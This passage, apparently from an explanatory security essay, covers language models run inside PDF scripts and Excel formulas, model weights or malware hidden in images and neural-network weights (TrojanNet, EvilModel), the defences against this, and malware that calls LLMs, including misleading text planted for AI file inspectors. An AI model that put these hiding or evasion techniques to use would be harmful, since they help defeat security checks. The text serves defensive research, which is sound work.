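Most PDFs contain only text, pictures and layout, but the format also allows JavaScript. A few lines of it can make an order form add up prices or reject an impossible date. The form's maker attaches a script to an event, such as opening the document or typing in a field, and the PDF viewer runs it when that happens.

These scripts have their own set of functions, and viewers differ in how many they support. According to *LinuxPDF* (ading2210, 2025), only Adobe Acrobat ever implemented the full specification, which includes 3D graphics, requests to web servers and a function that detects every monitor connected to the computer. Browsers support only a small part of it, for security reasons.

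Security researchers regularly report PDF scripts as a flaw to browser makers, who reply that the behaviour is intended. text/plain's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren’t* (2024) explains that a script in a PDF cannot read cookies or stored data, whichever site the PDF came from, and can send the window to another web address only after the user has clicked or typed something. A script in a web page has the rights of the site it came from, so it may be able to read the visitor's login cookies.

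Mozilla turned on PDF scripts by default in Firefox 88, in 2021. *Enable JS support in PDF.js for 88* gave form validation as a reason and noted that the change did not affect Firefox for Android. The scripts run in a sandbox, according to Mozilla Hacks' *Implementing form filling and accessibility in the Firefox PDF viewer* (2021). A Mozilla employee wrote on the Mozilla Connect forum that the scripts cannot use the network. The version of the viewer that Mozilla offers to other websites runs PDF scripts in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter compiled to Wasm.

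These restrictions still leave a script free to calculate, which is enough for a language model.

### Doom and Linux in a PDF

In early 2025, a few months before llm.pdf, a high school student with the username ading2210 showed how much a PDF script can compute by running the 1993 video game Doom inside a PDF, then the Linux operating system.

The hard part of running Doom in a PDF was displaying the picture. Scripts in Chrome's PDF viewer cannot draw freely or add new form fields, so the file must already contain everything that will appear on screen. Doom's screen has 320 by 200 pixels, and a separate field for each would mean 64,000 fields. ading2210's *DoomPDF* instead uses one text field for each of the 200 rows and fills it with characters that look lighter or darker from a distance, which gives six shades of grey. Updating the text takes about 80 milliseconds, which limits the game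 to about 12 frames a second.

The Linux file reuses this display and adds a keyboard made of on-screen buttons. It runs Linux in an embedded emulator, a program that imitates another computer's processor. The document is 6 MB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Minimal Linux OS runs in a 6MB PDF document in Chrome*.

Linux takes 30 to 60 seconds to start in the PDF, which ading2210 estimates is over 100 times slower than normal. It is slow mainly because Chrome's PDF viewer runs JavaScript without a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates frequently used parts of a script into machine instructions while the script runs. Without one, the browser has to interpret each operation every time it runs. JIT compilers have been a common source of security flaws, which is probably why Chrome's developers left one out of the PDF viewer.

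A language model in a PDF is just as slow, but its input and output are much simpler. It reads and writes text, so it needs only one form field for the prompt and another for the answer.

### How llm.pdf works

Evan Zhou published the code for *llm.pdf* (EvanZhouDev, 2025) on 30 March 2025 and last changed it two weeks later. The project's instructions, also included in gptenv's copy of *llm.pdf*, describe it as a proof of concept. Its two main parts are a version of llama.cpp translated into JavaScript and a GGUF model stored as text. A short Python script combines them into a PDF, so anyone who can run one command can make such a document from a model on their computer.

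llama.cpp is written in C++, which a PDF viewer cannot run. Zhou translated it with Emscripten, a tool that turns C and C++ programs into code for browsers. Emscripten normally produces Wasm, but Zhou used asm.js, an older format that is a restricted form of JavaScript. Wasm probably doesn't work in Chrome's PDF viewer, since the browser's JavaScript engine normally needs its compilers to run it.

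Mozilla introduced asm.js in 2013 to let browsers run large C++ programs, such as games, at close to their normal speed. C++ states in advance whether a variable is a whole number or a fraction, but JavaScript does not. asm.js marks this with ordinary operations that have a useful side effect. For example, a C++ function that adds two whole numbers becomes:

`function add(a, b) { a = a|0; b = b|0; return (a + b)|0; }`

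In JavaScript, `|0` converts a value to a 32-bit whole number. A browser that supports asm.js can use these conversions to infer the types and compile the program before it starts. Any other browser performs the conversions as it runs the program and gets the same result. The C++ program's memory becomes one long array of numbers, from which llm.pdf's engine reads the weights.

Wasm has since replaced asm.js on most websites. *Intent to unship* (Hunt, 2025) reported that about 0.2% of page loads in Firefox still contain an asm.js script. SpiderMonkey's *Saying goodbye to asm.js* (2026) announced that Mozilla had turned off special support for asm.js in Firefox 148 and plans to delete it. This shouldn't stop llm.pdf, because its engine is still valid JavaScript. Asm.js never had a speed advantage in Chrome's PDF viewer, which had no compiler to make use of it. Its only purpose there is to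 let a C++ program run where only JavaScript is accepted.

### Weights as text

A JavaScript program is text, and arbitrary bytes do not fit safely into text. Zhou therefore stores the model in base64, a common encoding that uses only 64 characters (capital and small letters, digits, and two symbols). Each character represents 6 bits, so three bytes, or 24 bits, become four characters.

A GGUF file, for instance, starts with the letters GGUF. Base64 turns the first three letters into R0dV, so a program that searches the PDF for the usual GGUF signature will not find it.

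Each character takes up one byte, so base64 adds a third to the size:

size as base64 = size in bytes × 4 ÷ 3

A model with 135 million parameters takes 135 MB at 8 bits per weight and 180 MB as base64. The actual 8-bit file of SmolLM2-135M is 145 MB and would become 193 MB as base64. PDF files can compress their contents, which would remove most of the third that base64 adds to the size on disk. But the viewer would still have to unpack the text and, at least briefly, hold both the 180 MB of text and the 135 MB of decoded weights in memory.

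### Five seconds per token

Zhou reports that a 135-million-parameter model takes around 5 seconds per token and warns that anything larger will probably be unreasonably slow. This rate applies to the prompt as well as the answer, so a 20-token question with a 100-token answer would take about 10 minutes.

The table extends this to a smaller and a larger model. Only the 5-second figure comes from Zhou. The other times are estimates based on the assumption that computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

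| Parameters | At 8 bits | As base64 | Time per token | 20-token question, 100-token answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 million | 15 MB | 20 MB | 0.6 seconds | About 1 minute |
| 135 million | 135 MB | 180 MB | 5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 800 million | 800 MB | 1.07 GB | 30 seconds | 1 hour |

For comparison, rbitr's small engine generated 4.2 tokens a second with a model of 1.1 billion parameters. That is 21 times llm.pdf's speed with a model about 8 times as large, so llm.pdf took roughly 170 times as long to do the same amount of work. The two developers used different computers and number formats, but the result is consistent with ading2210's estimate of a slowdown of over 100 times for Linux.

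Zhou recommends 8-bit models because they run fastest. On an ordinary computer, though, a 4-bit model is often faster, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory and a smaller model has fewer bytes to move. In an interpreter, memory is probably not the bottleneck, because every operation is slow. Unpacking two 4-bit numbers from each byte adds operations, so using fewer bits makes the PDF smaller but may make it even slower.

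### Which viewers run it

Zhou doesn't list the viewers that support llm.pdf, so the best evidence comes from similar files. Chrome is the viewer most likely to work, because it runs PDF scripts by default and can run the PDF versions of Doom and Linux, whose engines ading2210 translated into asm.js in the same way.

Firefox can run a language model in a PDF, though it may not run one built for Chrome. Tom's Hardware tried the Linux PDF in Firefox on a PC and it failed. In a Hacker News discussion copied by Brian Lovin, ading2210 says that the PDF version of Doom also runs only in Chromium-based browsers that use PDFium, Chrome's PDF engine. But a language model had already run in a PDF in Firefox before Zhou's project. trholding's *Llama 2 Everywhere (L2E)* puts a version of Karpathy's small llama2.c engine in a polyglot file that is both a PNG image and a PDF. The user downloads the image,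 changes the extension to .pdf and opens it in Firefox. Commenting on llm.pdf in another discussion, which frontpage copied, the developer said that versions without the PNG part could run in both Chrome and Firefox.

Edge is harder to assess because the sources conflict. TechSpot listed it among the browsers that could run the Linux PDF in early 2025, and text/plain says that Edge supports PDF scripts. But according to Microsoft's own documentation, Edge's PDF reader does not support JavaScript forms. This may be partly because Edge has had two PDF engines. *Microsoft Edge and Adobe partner to improve the PDF experience* (Turner, 2023) announced a move from the old engine to Adobe's on Windows 10 and 11. According to a later update, companies could opt out until February 2026, and Microsoft planned to remove the old engine in June 2026. A PDF that worked in Edge in early 2025 may no longer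 work there.

Adobe's engine in Edge is not the full Acrobat, and Turner promises only the features of the old engine, so Acrobat's long list of functions may not be available there. Even in Acrobat, which has those functions, llm.pdf may not run, since ading2210's Doom does not run there.

| Viewer | PDF scripts | Evidence from large programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | On by default | Doom and Linux run |
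| Firefox on a computer | On by default | L2E's model runs, Linux failed |
| Firefox for Android | Not included in the 2021 change | None |
| Edge | Sources disagree | Linux ran in early 2025 |
| Adobe Acrobat | Fullest support, but users can turn it off | Doom does not run |

A viewer that does not run scripts will still open the file and show the page and its form fields, but nothing happens when the user types a prompt.

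### Opening such a file at work

An employee who opens a stranger's PDF in Chrome may start a language model without installing anything. This does little harm by itself, because the model uses the processor and writes into a form field. In Chrome and Firefox, the PDF's script cannot read the employee's other files or cookies, or quietly send what the employee types to a server. In Chrome, it may be able to put some of the text into a web address and open that address after a click, but a script of a few lines could do the same without a model.

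A model would be useful to an attacker mainly if the document had to answer questions convincingly, but at 5 seconds per token the model is too slow for conversation. A 15-million-parameter model would be faster, but the known ones write children's stories. The 180 MB file would also be conspicuous because few forms are that large, and many email services refuse attachments of that size.

Ordinary PDF scripts, which can do harm without a language model, are a more serious problem, especially in Acrobat. Help Net Security's *Acrobat Reader zero-day exploited in the wild for many months (CVE-2026-34621)* describes a flaw that attackers had used since at least November 2025. According to Sophos' *Adobe Reader zero-day vulnerability in active exploitation*, the PDFs contained disguised JavaScript that ran as soon as someone opened them. It used Acrobat functions that should have been off limits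 and could steal data from the computer.

BeyondMachines' *Adobe Reader Zero-Day Exploited in Targeted Fingerprinting Campaign* advised users to turn off "Enable Acrobat JavaScript" in the program's preferences and to open untrusted PDFs in a browser such as Chrome or Edge. This is sensible protection against that attack, because browsers give PDF scripts far fewer functions, but browsers are also the viewers most likely to run llm.pdf. An organisation that wants to stop embedded models has to turn off PDF scripts in the browser too.

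An administrator may look in the wrong place for the setting that controls JavaScript in PDFs. In Chrome and Edge, turning off JavaScript for a website also turns it off for PDFs on that site, according to the blog text/plain. Firefox's general JavaScript setting doesn't affect PDFs, which have a separate setting, `pdfjs.enableScripting`. A website can normally tell browsers to block scripts on its pages by sending a Content-Security-Policy header, but Chromium ignores this header for PDFs.

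Turning off scripts also breaks legitimate forms. pdc@TD (2023), in *Microsoft Edge and JavaScript in PDFs*, complained that dozens of an organisation's PDFs had stopped working when its staff had to switch from Internet Explorer to Edge. Earlier in the same discussion, an expert had advised form makers never to rely on scripts working in viewers they do not control. That advice also applies to llm.pdf, because its maker cannot know which viewer the recipient will use.

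### A model made of spreadsheet formulas

A model can also run in a document that contains no script. In 2024, the software developer Ishan Anand published "Spreadsheets are all you need", an Excel workbook that calculates the output of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. This version has 124 million parameters, and its weights are in the cells. Anand made the workbook for teaching, and a reader can click on any step to see how the model arrives at its result. Anand says in Kowatek's *Once “too scary” to release, GPT-2 gets squeezed into an Excel spreadsheet* that even non-developers can explore how a real model works.

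Anand told a reporter that a language model suits Excel because it consists mainly of mathematical operations, according to The Decoder's *Developer squeezes entire GPT-2 AI model into a single Excel spreadsheet*. In this version of GPT-2, each token becomes a list of 768 values. To calculate one new value, the model typically multiplies each of the 768 by a weight and adds up the results. Excel can do this with a single built-in function:

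`=SUMPRODUCT(A1:A768, B1:B768)`

Column A would contain the values and column B the weights. The model needs many thousands of such sums for each token, and a few other functions that Excel has. Splitting the user's text into tokens was harder because spreadsheets are not designed for it.

Anand's workbook uses Excel's own calculation as its inference engine. The formulas only have to specify which numbers to multiply and add, because Excel already contains the code to do it. The llm.pdf file contains its own inference engine, which the viewer interprets.

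This convenience takes up a lot of space. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT's ancestor GPT-2 jammed into 1.25GB Excel sheet* gives the workbook's size as 1.25 GB, or about 10 bytes per weight. At 8 bits per weight, the same model would take 124 MB as plain data and 165 MB as base64. Most of the difference probably comes from Excel's number format, which uses 64 bits for each value and would need 992 MB for the weights alone.

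The workbook accepts at most 10 tokens of input, according to Office Watch, and predicts only the next token. Ordinary formulas don't change the cells they read from, so to get another token, someone has to add the new one to the input and let Excel recalculate. Anand recommends a recent version of Excel for Windows because the Mac and online versions have performance problems.

The method also works outside Excel. jpluimers (2024), on *GitHub*, describes a spreadsheet by Dabo Chen in Apple's .numbers format. It contains a much smaller model of about 85,000 parameters, based on Karpathy's nanoGPT design.

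### Why blocking scripts stops only one of them

An administrator can stop llm.pdf from running its model by turning off JavaScript in the PDF viewer, because the engine is a script. The file still contains the complete model. The closest equivalent in Excel is to block macros, which are programs that a workbook can contain, but this has no effect on a model made of formulas. Excel recalculates formulas whether or not macros are allowed, and ordinary workbooks such as budgets and price lists depend on that recalculation.

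Checking the file type does not help much either. Anand's workbook is in Excel's XLSB format, which can contain macros, so a cautious company might block it. But the more common XLSX format, which cannot contain macros, also stores formulas.

A model made only of arithmetic formulas can do less than a script because it can change only the values shown in cells. But a workbook without macros may still have access to the network. Excel for Windows has a WEBSERVICE function that requests data from a web address, and a formula could combine this function with the model's output.

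Excel's Protected View, which opens files from the internet as read-only, gives some protection. The user cannot type a new prompt until they click to enable editing, though people who work with spreadsheets from outside their company often do that. An organisation could also use content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) to replace every formula with its last calculated value. Anand's workbook would then show one fixed prediction, but the totals in an ordinary budget would also stop updating.

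## Weights hidden in images and in other neural networks

The font, the PDF and the spreadsheet all contain instructions as well as weights, so the right program can run the model by opening the file. A photograph can hold weights but no instructions. A neural network can hold a second model's weights, which its ordinary users will never run. In both cases, someone needs a separate program to recover the hidden model.

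### Why a picture cannot run a model

Photo formats such as JPEG and PNG have no instructions for repeating a calculation or calling a function, so an image viewer only displays the numbers in the file as colours, whatever they encode. SVG drawings, by contrast, can contain JavaScript.

Running a model from a photograph therefore takes an inference engine and an extractor, which has to know which bits to read and in what order. (A polyglot image is a different case and a matter for file scanning.)

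### How many photographs a model needs

A colour image usually has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each is a number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits. Overwriting the last bit changes a value by at most 1. For example, 150, which is 10010110 in binary, becomes 151. The space available is:

capacity in bytes = pixels × 3 × hidden bits per colour value ÷ 8

A 12-megapixel photograph can hold 4.5 MB of hidden data at one bit per colour value (12,000,000 pixels × 3 colour values × 1 bit ÷ 8 bits per byte).

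| Model | Weights | Photographs needed | Their uncompressed size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 million parameters at 8 bits | 15 MB | 4 | 144 MB |
| 135 million parameters at 8 bits | 135 MB | 30 | 1.08 GB |
| 9 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4.5 GB | 1,000 | 36 GB |

The actual files need a few more photographs. SmolLM2-135M, at 145 MB, needs 33, and Qwen3.5-9B, at 5.68 GB, needs 1,263. The images are eight times as large as the weights because only one bit in eight is used. Lossless compression shrinks the picture but can barely shrink the hidden bits, which look random. Using two bits per colour value would halve the number of photographs but change each picture more.

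A standard classroom example hides a file much smaller than a language model. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) mentions a textbook that hides the whole of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in a single picture of Alice.

More sophisticated methods can store much less data per image. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) considered HiDDeN, which uses neural networks to hide data and stores 0.203 bits per pixel. They calculated that hiding ResNet50, an image classifier with 25.6 million 32-bit parameters, would take about 4 billion pixels. That is 337 photographs of 12 megapixels, compared with 23 for the simple method. They thought so many images would probably arouse suspicion, so they looked for a different carrier.

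### Recompression

Data in the last bits survives only if the image file stays unchanged. Most photographs are JPEG files, and JPEG saves space by discarding detail. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. An image viewer calculates the colours from these rounded amounts, so a value that was 150 may come back as 148 or 153.

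Lossy compression at ordinary quality settings leaves the last bit of each pixel value close to random, although the eye doesn't notice the difference. About half the hidden bits will be right, as they would be by chance, and no error-correcting code can recover a message from that. Many messaging apps and social networks recompress uploaded photographs, and resizing does similar damage. The sender would therefore need a lossless format such as PNG and a service that delivers files unchanged.

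Other methods hide data in JPEG's rounded amounts rather than in the colours, but they have struggled to store much, according to *Unified Steganography via Implicit Neural Representation* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

The same weakness gives an organisation a simple defence. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, it can replace the last bits of every image that passes through with random ones. This destroys any data hidden there without visibly changing ordinary photographs, and the organisation doesn't need to know which images contained hidden data.

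### Detecting hidden data in images

If nobody alters the images, an inspector can still look for statistical traces. In an ordinary photograph, some colour values are more common than their neighbours. For example, many more pixels may have a red value of 150 than 151. Filling the last bits with random-looking data makes the two values about equally common, and a program can easily check for this across 36 million colour values. The trace becomes clearer as the data fills more of the image. This makes a language model harder to hide than a password, because even a small model fills several photographs, while a password takes up only a few dozen bits.

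Newer tools that use neural networks to hide one picture inside another are also easy to detect. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Secrets Are Showing*, cite earlier work in which 50 pairs of images, one with a hidden picture and one without, could be enough to train an effective detector for one tool. They tested whether an outsider could also see the hidden picture. They trained the decoder of one tool, HiNet, in the usual way and applied it to images from ten other tools that were not used in its training.

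The extracted pictures still showed traces of the cover image, but people could often recognise what was in them. Liu and colleagues measured this by using an image-recognition model to search a large collection for the original of each extracted picture. On one set of photographs, the top match was correct for 0.6% to 64.6% of the pictures, depending on the tool. Changing how the decoder was trained raised the best result to 96.6% but worsened the results for some of the other tools.

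An outsider may not be able to recover a language model in the same way. A hidden picture is still recognisable if it comes out blurred, but an extractor for weights has to read nearly every bit correctly. The detectors are more relevant, because an inspector can block a file without knowing what is in it. But they were also designed for hidden pictures, which change the cover image differently from data stored in the last bits.

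### A secret network in the same weights

A neural network has one advantage over a photograph as a carrier: people expect it to be large. Researchers and companies routinely publish models, and a file of several gigabytes attracts no attention. Guo and colleagues imagine an industrial spy who trains a harmless-looking model for public release and hides the employer's secret model inside it. An accomplice can then download the public model like anyone else.

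Their method, TrojanNet, makes the secret model by reordering the public model's weights, so it adds no new ones. Suppose part of a network has the weights 0.3, −0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, and receives the inputs 1, 2, 0 and 1. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results gives 0.6. A secret key might reorder the weights to 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.1, and the same inputs would then give 1.3. With millions of weights, the reordered network can do something completely different from the original.

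Putting the weights in an arbitrary order would produce a useless network, so Guo and colleagues train both networks together. At each step, the training program measures the error on the public task with the weights in their original order, and on the secret task with the weights in the secret order. It then adjusts the shared weights to reduce the sum of the two errors. The accomplice needs only the key, from which a program can generate the secret order for every layer. The key can be a few hundred bits long, or even a memorable password.

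Guo and colleagues tested this with ResNet50 and four sets of images. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, SVHN contains house numbers, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. For each pair of tasks, they trained one set of weights to do both. They then trained one set to do all four. The table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly.

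| Task | Network for this task only | Four networks in the same weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10 | 94.45% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR100 | 75.14% | 74.89% |
| SVHN | 97.94% | 97.73% |
| GTSRB | 97.61% | 97.52% |

Guo and colleagues fitted ten networks into the same weights by training ResNet50 with ten different keys on the same task. Average accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 2.9 on CIFAR100. The smaller ResNet18 lost more accuracy.

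The figures in the table come from a version whose hidden networks are easy to detect. ResNet50 normally uses batch normalisation, which keeps the values in each layer within a suitable range and stores some statistics to do so. These statistics differ for each order of the weights, so the file needs an extra set for every secret network, and an inspector could count the sets. Group normalisation avoids this problem because it needs no stored statistics, but hiding networks this way reduces accuracy more. Accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 93.35% for a single network to 90.04% for four.

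All of these experiments used image classifiers, and ResNet50 is much larger than such simple tasks require. A language model may have less capacity to spare, so hiding one in another of the same size could do more damage. The secret network also cannot start by itself. A person who downloads and runs the carrier gets only the public model, and the accomplice has to reorder the weights before an engine can run the secret one. An investigator who finds the key can do the same, but would still have to work out where the secret model came from.

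### What the hardness theorem shows

Guo and colleagues also proved a theorem about how hard it is to find a secret network. They assume an inspector who has the carrier, understands the method, knows what the secret task might be and has labelled examples of it, but lacks the key. The inspector must decide whether any order of the carrier's weights keeps the error on those examples below a given maximum.

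According to the theorem, this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed order is quick, but no known method finds a working order quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. One layer of ResNet50 has about 1.21 × 10^152,336 possible orders.

The theorem concerns only the worst case. It implies that some combinations of networks and examples are hard, but does not establish whether those involving a typical ResNet50 are. The proof constructs its hard cases from known logic and ordering problems. For numerical predictions, it uses a model with a single layer of weights, all 1 or −1, which is very different from a trained image classifier. Many NP-complete problems have hard cases of this kind but are manageable in practice. Guo and colleagues accurately describe detection as infeasible "in its general form", but the paper's abstract omits this qualification.

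The theorem also does not cover an inspector who guesses the key. It concerns every possible order of the weights, but in a real secret network, a program generates the order from a key. If the key is a memorable password, the inspector can try likely passwords and test each resulting network on the examples. A random key of a few hundred bits would rule this out. The theorem also does not cover other evidence, such as extra sets of statistics or unusual patterns in the weights.

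Finding an order of the weights that works would not prove that anyone had hidden a network. Guo and colleagues took a network trained only on CIFAR100, with nothing hidden in it, and reordered its weights to resemble those of a separate CIFAR10 network as closely as possible. The reordered network classified 90.6% of the CIFAR10 images correctly. A deliberately hidden network did only about two percentage points better, so an inspector who treated 90% accuracy as proof would accuse innocent people.

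The order that Guo and colleagues found by matching the weights is a list as long as the network itself, and it contains most of the information about the second network. A deliberate order, however, comes from a short key, so finding a short key that turns one model into another useful one would be much stronger evidence that someone hid the second model on purpose.

### Related methods

Later researchers hid networks without reordering all the weights. *Steganography of Steganographic Networks* (2023) keeps the parts of the secret network that matter most to that network but little to an ordinary task. It then trains the rest to perform the ordinary task, and the receiver can restore the secret network. *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network* (2024) uses a carrier network that removes noise from pictures and has gaps among its weights. A key generates numbers to fill the gaps. One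 set turns the carrier into a network that hides pictures, and another turns it into a network that recovers them.

Song and colleagues use a small network that stores a picture, sound or video in its weights. A shared key determines which weights represent the secret data and which represent the cover. They hide data rather than a working model.

### Malware in the weights

Weights can also hold data unrelated to neural networks. Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, replaced some of the weights of an image classifier, AlexNet, with malware. The 178 MB model could hold 26.8 MB of malware and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. After they retrained the remaining weights, it could hold 36.9 MB, about a fifth of the file, within the same limit. That would be enough for the 15-million-parameter story model at 16 bits per weight.

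Neural networks can still work after some of their weights are replaced, because many weights contribute little to the result. When Wang and colleagues replaced half the neurons in one layer, accuracy fell only from 93.75% to 93.11%, but when they replaced the whole layer, the network did no better than guessing.

Small models have less room for hidden data. Wang and colleagues also tested published image classifiers without retraining them. The 548 MB VGG19 kept its accuracy of 74.2% with 12.8 MB of malware inside. The accuracy of the 13.55 MB MobileNet fell from 71.9% to 39.7% with 3.4 MB of malware and to 0.1% with 7.1 MB, a loss that anyone trying to use the model would notice.

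In 2021, Wang and colleagues uploaded some of the altered models to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. None of the 58 products flagged them, although dozens had detected the same malware when it was in separate files. Antivirus programs often look for known sequences of bytes, which are broken up when the malware is spread across the weights. The test covered general antivirus products, so it does not show whether a tool designed for models would also miss these files.

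The malware also cannot start by itself. Wang and colleagues assume that the victim's computer already has a program that can extract it. That program is ordinary software, which a security product may be able to recognise.

### How many bits a model can spare

A 32-bit weight has one bit for the sign, eight for the rough magnitude and 23 for the digits. The last digits make very little difference. Overwriting the lowest 16 bits changes a weight by less than 1%, and overwriting the lowest 20 changes it by less than 12.5%.

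Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, measured how much data can be hidden in a network's weights. They trained three kinds of network to sort malware into ten families, then overwrote the low bits of each weight with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They could overwrite at least 20 bits per weight in all three networks with little loss of accuracy, and 24 in the largest, a transformer with 175.7 million weights. The paper gives the transformer's capacity as 3.92 GB, but this cannot be right, because the whole model takes up only 703 MB. They seem to have counted bits as bytes, and the correct figure is about 527 MB.

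Agrawal and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten kinds of model. They could overwrite between 19 and 27 bits per weight before accuracy fell by about one percentage point. InceptionV3, an image classifier, had the largest total capacity, at 44.74 MB. Most of its weights came from earlier training on a different task, however, and the researchers could overwrite only 14 bits in each of those.

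If a language model with 135 million parameters could also spare 20 of the 32 bits in each parameter, it could hold 337.5 MB of hidden data. That is enough for a second model of the same size stored at 16 bits per parameter, which takes 270 MB. But both studies tested classifiers on a single problem with ten categories. Writing coherent text is harder, so a language model may need more of its bits.

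A more important limit is that few people distribute language models at 32 bits per weight. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) uses spare bits as a guide to how far a model can be compressed. If overwriting 20 bits of each weight does no harm, the model probably doesn't need them, and quantisation can remove them. A 4-bit GGUF file has already lost most of the space for hiding data. The large capacities in these studies therefore apply mainly to models in high-precision formats, and converting such a model to a smaller format also makes it safer.

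### Detecting and erasing data in weights

Researchers have developed detectors for data hidden in the low bits of weights. One of them, Model X-Ray, needs only a few training examples, according to *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026). But detectors can miss data hidden in other ways. *MEASER* (2025) spread its payload across a language model's most influential weights, and a published detector failed to find even a small payload. Checking billions of weights also takes a lot of computing power.

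Hidden data in a neural network, as in a photograph, is often easier to erase than to find. Foundjem and colleagues hid two pieces of malware in four transformer models that classify text or images, then overwrote the lowest 19 bits of each affected weight. An extractor could read nearly every hidden bit correctly before the overwriting but only about half afterwards, which is no better than guessing. The models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Error-correcting codes did not help the attacker, because the overwritten bits retained none of the original data.

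Converting the weights to 8 bits worked about as well in a simpler version of the test. A user who quantises a downloaded 32-bit model to save memory may therefore destroy hidden data without knowing it was there. Adding random noise was much less reliable.

These defences work only against data hidden in the bits they overwrite. Removing the payload in *MEASER* meant changing so many bits that the language model's performance dropped sharply. A secret network like the one Guo and colleagues made would probably also survive, because it uses the same weights as the public network and should tolerate losing the lowest bits just as well.

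Changing the order of the weights could deal with both problems. Within a layer, two neurons can swap places without affecting the output, provided their incoming and outgoing connections move with them. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) extended this to every weight in a language model, whereas earlier methods had moved less than two thirds of them. The reordered model should give the same answers apart from small rounding errors, but a program that reads hidden data from particular positions will get different values.

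In their tests, reordering the weights completely disrupted extraction by existing methods and affected the model less than a quantisation level that people consider nearly lossless. Reordering should also break the secret networks of Guo and colleagues, because the keys to those networks refer to specific positions. Wood and Stringer showed that the order of the weights can carry data, but a random reordering erases that too.

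A company can apply these measures to any model it downloads, even if it has no reason to suspect the file. But a modified model no longer matches the publisher's checksum, so the company should verify the download first and record its changes.

Hidden weights have so far been mainly a research topic. Wood and Stringer say that real attacks with compromised models typically keep the malicious part in code and data outside the weights. Foundjem and colleagues cite a study that confirmed 14 malicious files on Hugging Face and found that unsafe file formats were widespread there. An attacker who can use a format such as pickle, which can run code when a file is loaded, has little need to hide anything in the weights.

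## Malware that carries or borrows a language model

Malware can send prompts to an online language model, use a model already on the victim's computer, or carry its own weights. Malware that relies on an online service can be as small as any other program, but it stops working if the provider cuts off its access. Using an installed model avoids that problem, though few computers have a suitable one. Malware with its own weights needs neither a provider nor an installed model, but it has to move gigabytes of data and find hardware that can run the model.

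### Malware that calls a remote model

CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported the malware LAMEHUG in July 2025. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* calls it the earliest known malware with AI built in. LAMEHUG sends written requests to a Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face and runs the commands it returns. Google's researchers call the same program PROMPTSTEAL and attribute it to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Larsen, one of those researchers, describes it in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* as the first malware Google had seen using a language model in live operations. Google also found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that uses Google's Gemini model to help rewrite itself and evade detection.

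The model behind LAMEHUG has 32 billion parameters, so its weights would take up 16 GB even at 4 bits each. The malware calls a remote copy instead, so it only has to send and receive a few lines of text.

CLOSEDQUORUM is a Windows program built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, and it uses language models to choose its next action. Researchers at the security company Cisco Talos described it in September 2026. Most malware of this kind receives commands from a server that the attacker controls, which defenders try to find and block. CLOSEDQUORUM instead prompts four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to choose from a fixed menu of actions, such as stealing data or making sure the malware survives a restart. The action with the most votes wins, and DeepSeek's choice breaks ties.

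CLOSEDQUORUM is 16.4 MB, about the size of the 15-million-parameter story model at 8 bits, so it could not hold a model capable of making such decisions. It may never have worked in practice. The copy Talos examined had placeholders instead of access keys for the four services, and the researchers worked out its behaviour from the code without ever seeing it run against a real target.

### What CAIRN looks for

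Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM with CAIRN, a free toolkit for tracking malware that uses AI, which Cisco Talos' *Tool Talk* announced on 22 September 2026. CAIRN works only with metadata about files, so an analyst doesn't have to download or run the malware. It looks for four kinds of trace:

- prompts stored in the program
- the web addresses of AI providers
- the logic that connects the model's answers to the program's actions
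- text meant to mislead an AI system that inspects the file.

CAIRN sorts the results into three tiers, according to Help Net Security. A file enters the lowest tier if it contains any text related to AI, which is weak evidence because an ordinary chat application would contain such text too. The middle tier requires a combination of traces that suggests the program uses a model. The top tier is for confirmed, named malware families.

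The toolkit can also link files that share a submitter, a web domain, an AI provider or an import hash, which is a fingerprint of the outside functions a program uses. The researchers traced one piece of misleading text to a well-known instructor in security testing. The same text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in an attack.

Malware that carries its own weights would lack one of these four traces, the provider's address. It would still need prompts and some way of acting on the answers, so CAIRN could probably find it if those parts were readable. If the attacker encrypted them, CAIRN would have much less to find.

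### Ransomware 3.0

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. In 2025, researchers at New York University built a prototype called Ransomware 3.0. It contains written instructions that a language model turns into attack code on the victim's computer. The security company ESET found a copy that August, named it PromptLock and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware. The researchers then said that the program was theirs, and it was not part of an attack.

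PromptLock uses OpenAI's gpt-oss 20b but does not contain it. It sends its prompts to Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally runs on the user's own computer, but it can also accept requests over a network. If the victim already has Ollama and gpt-oss 20b, the malware can use them without sending any prompts off the machine. Otherwise, the attacker can run Ollama on a separate server and connect the malware to it.

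The model has 20 billion parameters, so it needs at least 10 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Its size explains why the prototype does not include it, but also means most computers would not already have it.

### A worm that takes its model along

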